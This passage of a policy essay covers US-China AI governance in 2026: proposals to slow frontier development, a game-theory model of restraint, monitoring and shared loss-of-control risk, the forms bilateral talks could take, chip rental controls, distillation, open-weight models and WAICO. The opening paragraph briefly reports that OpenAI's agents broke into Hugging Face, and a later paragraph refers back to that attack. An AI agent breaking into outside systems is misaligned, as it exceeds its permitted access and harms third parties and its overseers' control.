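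Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta, doubts that the whole industry needs to slow down. ETV Bharat reported in September that he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Zuckerberg wants labs to rely on independent evaluators and advisers, while Altman and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that companies would pace themselves safely. OpenAI did pause some of its training in the summer, but only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

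A company that delays a model on its own also loses ground to competitors that don't. Amodei replies, according to NTV, that one company ignoring the rules can endanger the public even if most are careful. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants both a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Companies would need the government's help even for a voluntary slowdown, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

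Other critics think a speed limit is too weak. Congressman Ro Khanna wants to ban self-improving AI, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would send a clearer message than a speed limit, but its drafters would still have to decide whether an agent that repairs a training cluster counts as improving itself.

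The evaluators may not see enough to enforce either a ban or a limit. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) supports much of Amodei's plan but warns that companies could write risk reports that satisfy the law and reveal little. It also says that companies have not given embedded evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A company that closes part of its research to evaluators for that reason could also hide a violation there.

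## Incentives to comply and the form of the talks

Inspectors will never catch every violation of a limit on AI research, and the United States and China don't trust each other enough to do without inspectors. An agreement can still hold if each government expects to do worse by cheating than by complying. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when that is true.

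### A game for two countries

Each country chooses either to restrain its AI development or to race ahead, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers in the table are invented, and a higher number means a better result for that country.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3 for each | 0 for A, 4 for B |
| **A races** | 4 for A, 0 for B | 1 for each |

The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer mutual restraint to a race. But if B restrains itself, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining itself. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining itself. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. So does B, and each gets 1.

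Monitoring can change the result. If A cheats, B finds out in time with probability *d* and starts racing too. A then gets 1 if B catches it and 4 if not, which on average is

*d* × 1 + (1 − *d*) × 4 = 4 − 3*d*.

Restraint is stable when this is no more than 3, so *d* must be at least one third. Monitoring that misses two violations in three could therefore be enough. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gets a similar threshold of about 32 percent from a more detailed game with different invented payoffs.

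The threshold depends heavily on how much a country gains by cheating. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, perhaps because it gave lasting military superiority, *d* would have to be at least 78 percent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 report on monitoring devices for chips, therefore looks for the type of agreement that gives the first country to break it the smallest advantage. False alarms also raise the threshold. If honest countries faced a 10 percent chance of a false alarm that restarted the race, complying would be worth only 2.8 on average, and *d* would have to be at least 40 percent.

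Deterring a violation is also different from preventing one. In Gan's example, a country that cheats anyway still has a 68 percent chance of getting away with it. A government that could not survive a rival's successful violation would want much better monitoring than the deterrence threshold requires.

Monitoring takes money and staff, the only costs Gan counts, and neither country in the table would spend more than 2 on it, because that is all it gains from mutual restraint. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that secrecy is the greater obstacle, since inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to threaten a country's security.

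The time available to respond can also shrink. In Gan's example, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has paused, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so two years later the rival would need only 5.7 months. To have a one-third chance of finding the rival's project before it catches up, inspectors would need about a 3 percent chance of finding it each month at the start of the pause, and about 7 percent two years later.

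With Gan's payoffs, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. The exact times mean little because the inputs are invented, but a pause that lets countries keep building data centres would probably get harder to police. Limiting new chips as well would slow this down.

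### A danger that both countries share

The table leaves out the possibility that a racing country loses control of its AI. Suppose this happens with probability *p* and leaves both countries with 0. A lone racer then expects 4 × (1 − *p*), which is less than 3 if *p* is above 25 percent. At 40 percent, racing alone is worth 2.4 and a mutual race 0.6. Each country now wants to restrain itself if the other does, even without inspectors, but still wants to race if the other races.

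Katzke and Futerman (2025) call this a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* and argue that a race to superintelligence would be one. Governments would race because they expected superintelligence to defeat any military. But losing control of a system that powerful would be catastrophic, and it would probably have developed too quickly for safety research to keep up.

The argument works only if both governments believe the danger is large. If they put it at 10 percent, racing alone is worth 3.6, so each is again tempted to race. The shared danger still helps a little by lowering the required *d* from 33 percent to 22 percent.

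Doubt about the other government is just as damaging. If the danger is 40 percent, a country should restrain itself only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that its rival will do the same. If Washington took the danger seriously but suspected that Beijing did not, it would expect Beijing to race and would race too.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. It would hold back if inspections or talks convinced it that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10 percent.

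*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more pessimistic. It treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma because defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while loss of control lies in the future. But in its formula, each country's payoff rises with its own AI capability and falls with its rival's, and no term represents a catastrophe. The formula therefore can't show that countries would still race if they feared one.

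Some officials do talk the way the formula describes. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Evidence could change such views on either side. The Center for American Progress reports that Helen Toner, who heads the research centre CSET, suggests Washington could influence Beijing by honestly showing what it has learned from incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

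### What kind of talks to hold

Analysts who want the two governments to talk disagree about what the talks should achieve. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wants agreements that constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Paul Triolo wants a crisis-management system with red lines around cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander, who think both men expect too much, want experts to exchange methods without bargaining.

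Sheehan favours parallel action, with talks that help each country improve its safety work and learn what the other is doing. The Center for American Progress wants the governments to discuss slowing frontier development, starting with a shared definition of a genuine security threat.

The Geneva talks of May 2024, where American technical experts met a Chinese delegation led by political officials, are a rough test of these ideas.

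| Type of talks | Who needs to attend | How it might have gone in Geneva |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated constraints (McGuire) | Officials who can make concessions, and engineers who know how to check them | Badly, since the two sides had sent different kinds of people |
| Crisis management with red lines (Triolo) | Security and laboratory experts, with officials who can approve red lines | Diplomats could have named contacts, but not settled technical triggers |
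| Technical exchange (MacCarthy and Schonander) | Experts of the same kind on both sides | Badly, because the Americans had too few counterparts |
| Parallel action (Sheehan) | People who can explain their own country's practice | Least affected, because each country could still act at home |
| Talks on pacing (Center for American Progress) | Officials, scientists and companies | Badly, without companies or an agreed definition of the threat |

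The Geneva meeting is weak evidence on its own, especially as Chinese technical ministries did take part in supporting roles. Still, it counts most against a purely technical exchange, which depends entirely on both sides sending comparable experts. Sending senior officials and experts together, as MacCarthy and Schonander suggest, would help, but a delegation could still raise chip controls if its government cared about them most.

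Parallel action is the best option because it depends least on what a meeting can achieve. Six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi could each promise human control of nuclear weapons because each already favoured it. But Sheehan's approach gives each country only weak evidence of what the other is doing. He wants officials to judge whether their counterparts understand a risk, but an official could explain a risk well while her government ignored it. Sheehan concedes that the approach may not be enough.

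The game suggests different kinds of talks for different measures. A country gains from testing its own models for dangerous abilities whatever its rival does, so countries can exchange advice about tests without bargaining. A country could lose its lead by limiting training, so a limit needs negotiated terms and a good chance of detecting violations. Starting with the exchanges is sensible, but they won't lead to limits by themselves.

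The official dialogue most resembles a technical exchange with a crisis channel. According to ChinaTechNews.com, Bessent also warned in his 10 November speech against illusions about the two countries' differences on AI. According to VOA, McGuire, despite his ambitions, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve given their current relations.

### Chip controls

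American export controls limit which AI chips Chinese companies can buy, but those companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced a rule against such rentals.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule covers data centres anywhere in the world. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies based in China, or with a parent company there, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A cluster of that size would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations, so the rule covers clusters far smaller than those used to train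 frontier models.

Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to get permission. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says officials will consider applications case by case.

The United States argues that renting a chip gives a company the same computing power as owning one, so companies can easily avoid a control that covers only sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as closing that gap while still promoting legitimate sales abroad. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said Chinese companies had exploited such loopholes for years, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict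 China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. A supporter of an AI agreement could also defend the controls, because a larger American lead leaves more time to respond if China cheats.

According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that Washington applies its law to dealings between companies in other countries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both ministries said the rule went against what the leaders had agreed. The complaint about jurisdiction has some merit, since a Malaysian data centre may now need American permission to serve a Chinese customer. Washington would reply that the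 centre chose to use American technology.

Chip controls also make restraint less attractive to China, because an agreement would commit it to staying behind. If mutual restraint were worth 2 to Beijing instead of 3, the detection threshold would rise from one third to two thirds. The controls would also make a secret Chinese project less likely to succeed. If that reduced the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the threshold would be one half, still above the original one third. So chip controls, which make Washington more comfortable with an agreement, may also require better monitoring of Beijing.

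McGuire, Sheehan, and MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep chips out of the AI talks. Sheehan argues that a government that adopts safety measures only in return for chips will carry them out half-heartedly. Keeping the two separate will be hard, however, because the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the new chip rule, and the treasury secretary leads the AI dialogue. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the rule might affect the dialogue. But the rule did not stop the Shenzhen meeting, after which Bessent reported the understanding on military AI.

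### Copied models and open models

American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, in which a developer asks a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is usually much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers independently. White House officials made the accusation publicly after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the administration issued a warning about distillation in September. Beijing says American chip controls are meant to hold back China's development.

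Copying matters to an agreement because it affects how quickly a rival can catch up. In Gan's example, ideas that spread from the leader account for 81 percent of the follower's early progress, though this figure depends on the assumptions in Gan's model and includes ideas that spread by means other than distillation. The Center for American Progress fears that the two governments could spend all their time on copying and chip controls. The governments could leave the commercial dispute to trade officials and still discuss whether a copied model keeps the original's safeguards.

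Open-weight models raise a different problem because nobody can recall them. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to it. Anthropic withdrew the model from public use, and the government later lifted the restriction. If Fable had been open-weight, people around the world could have kept their copies and removed the safeguards, so any limit on an open-weight model has to apply before release.

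China presents openness as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate it. Roytburg reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. The American government has encouraged open models too, and praised their "geostrategic value" in its July 2025 plan. In 2026 the government considered acting against Chinese open-weight models, but technology companies objected and it has not acted.

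A ban on open models therefore looks unlikely and would mainly affect China. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see American pressure on the subject as an attempt to make its companies less competitive. They suggest joint work on safeguards that users can't easily remove, a technical problem that neither country has solved. The governments could also test both open and closed models for specific dangerous abilities before release. Some experts read a July speech by Xi as a sign that he might restrict Chinese open models if they caused security problems, so Beijing may be willing to discuss the issue.

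### Safety rules as a way to deny technology

Other countries worry that the leading AI powers will use safety as a reason to keep technology from them. Pakistan told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Iran made a similar argument at the first summit of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China founded in July. According to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, an Iranian official said restrictions would widen the gaps between countries. Iran has an interest in this argument because it is under American chip controls.

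The new American rule will not reassure them. Indonesia and Brazil, two of the five countries it names, are founding members of WAICO, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Washington's stated reason is the risk that companies there will pass chips on to China, which is unrelated to WAICO membership. But an Indonesian university with no intention of passing chips on may still have to wait for a licence.

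A fairer safety rule would also bind the countries that wrote it. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would do this and deprive nobody of a useful technology. Chip licences, by contrast, restrict only the buyers. Compulsory testing could apply to everyone, but rich companies could afford it most easily. Governments could make testing more acceptable by helping poorer countries pay for it and train their own evaluators. China has already offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years.

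### Whether two powers are enough

WAICO had 38 signatories by late November, up from 29 in July, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru. Its founding agreement aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). These aims are too broad to define what developers may not build.

UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that, before the Shenzhen summit, China's ambassador to Washington invited the United States to join Waico. The United States has its own initiative, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of AI and chips against China. Participants at a G7 meeting in 2026 also floated an American-led coalition to shape AI rules. Either group could help its members agree among themselves, but neither would bring the United States and China into the same talks.

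The United States and China can settle details faster than the 128 members of the Geneva weapons convention, any of which can block a decision. The two countries can set up an incident channel, make a promise about nuclear launch or agree on rules for their own patrol boats without involving anyone else. They might also be able to slow frontier AI development temporarily on their own, as long as everyone else is well behind.

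When WAICO was founded, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). If every country joined detailed negotiations, they would be very slow, but some measures can't work without countries beyond the major powers. A criminal group can download an open-weight model anywhere, so a ban on AI-made biological weapons needs police and laboratories in many countries. Countries that buy or build their own armed drones would have to join any effective limit on autonomous weapons.

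Of the proposed guardrails, compute monitoring depends most directly on other countries. Most of the companies that dominate chip production are in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, and Chinese companies rent chips in Southeast Asia. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Washington and Beijing would need records like these to check each other's use of foreign data centres, and only governments such as Malaysia's can require companies to keep them.
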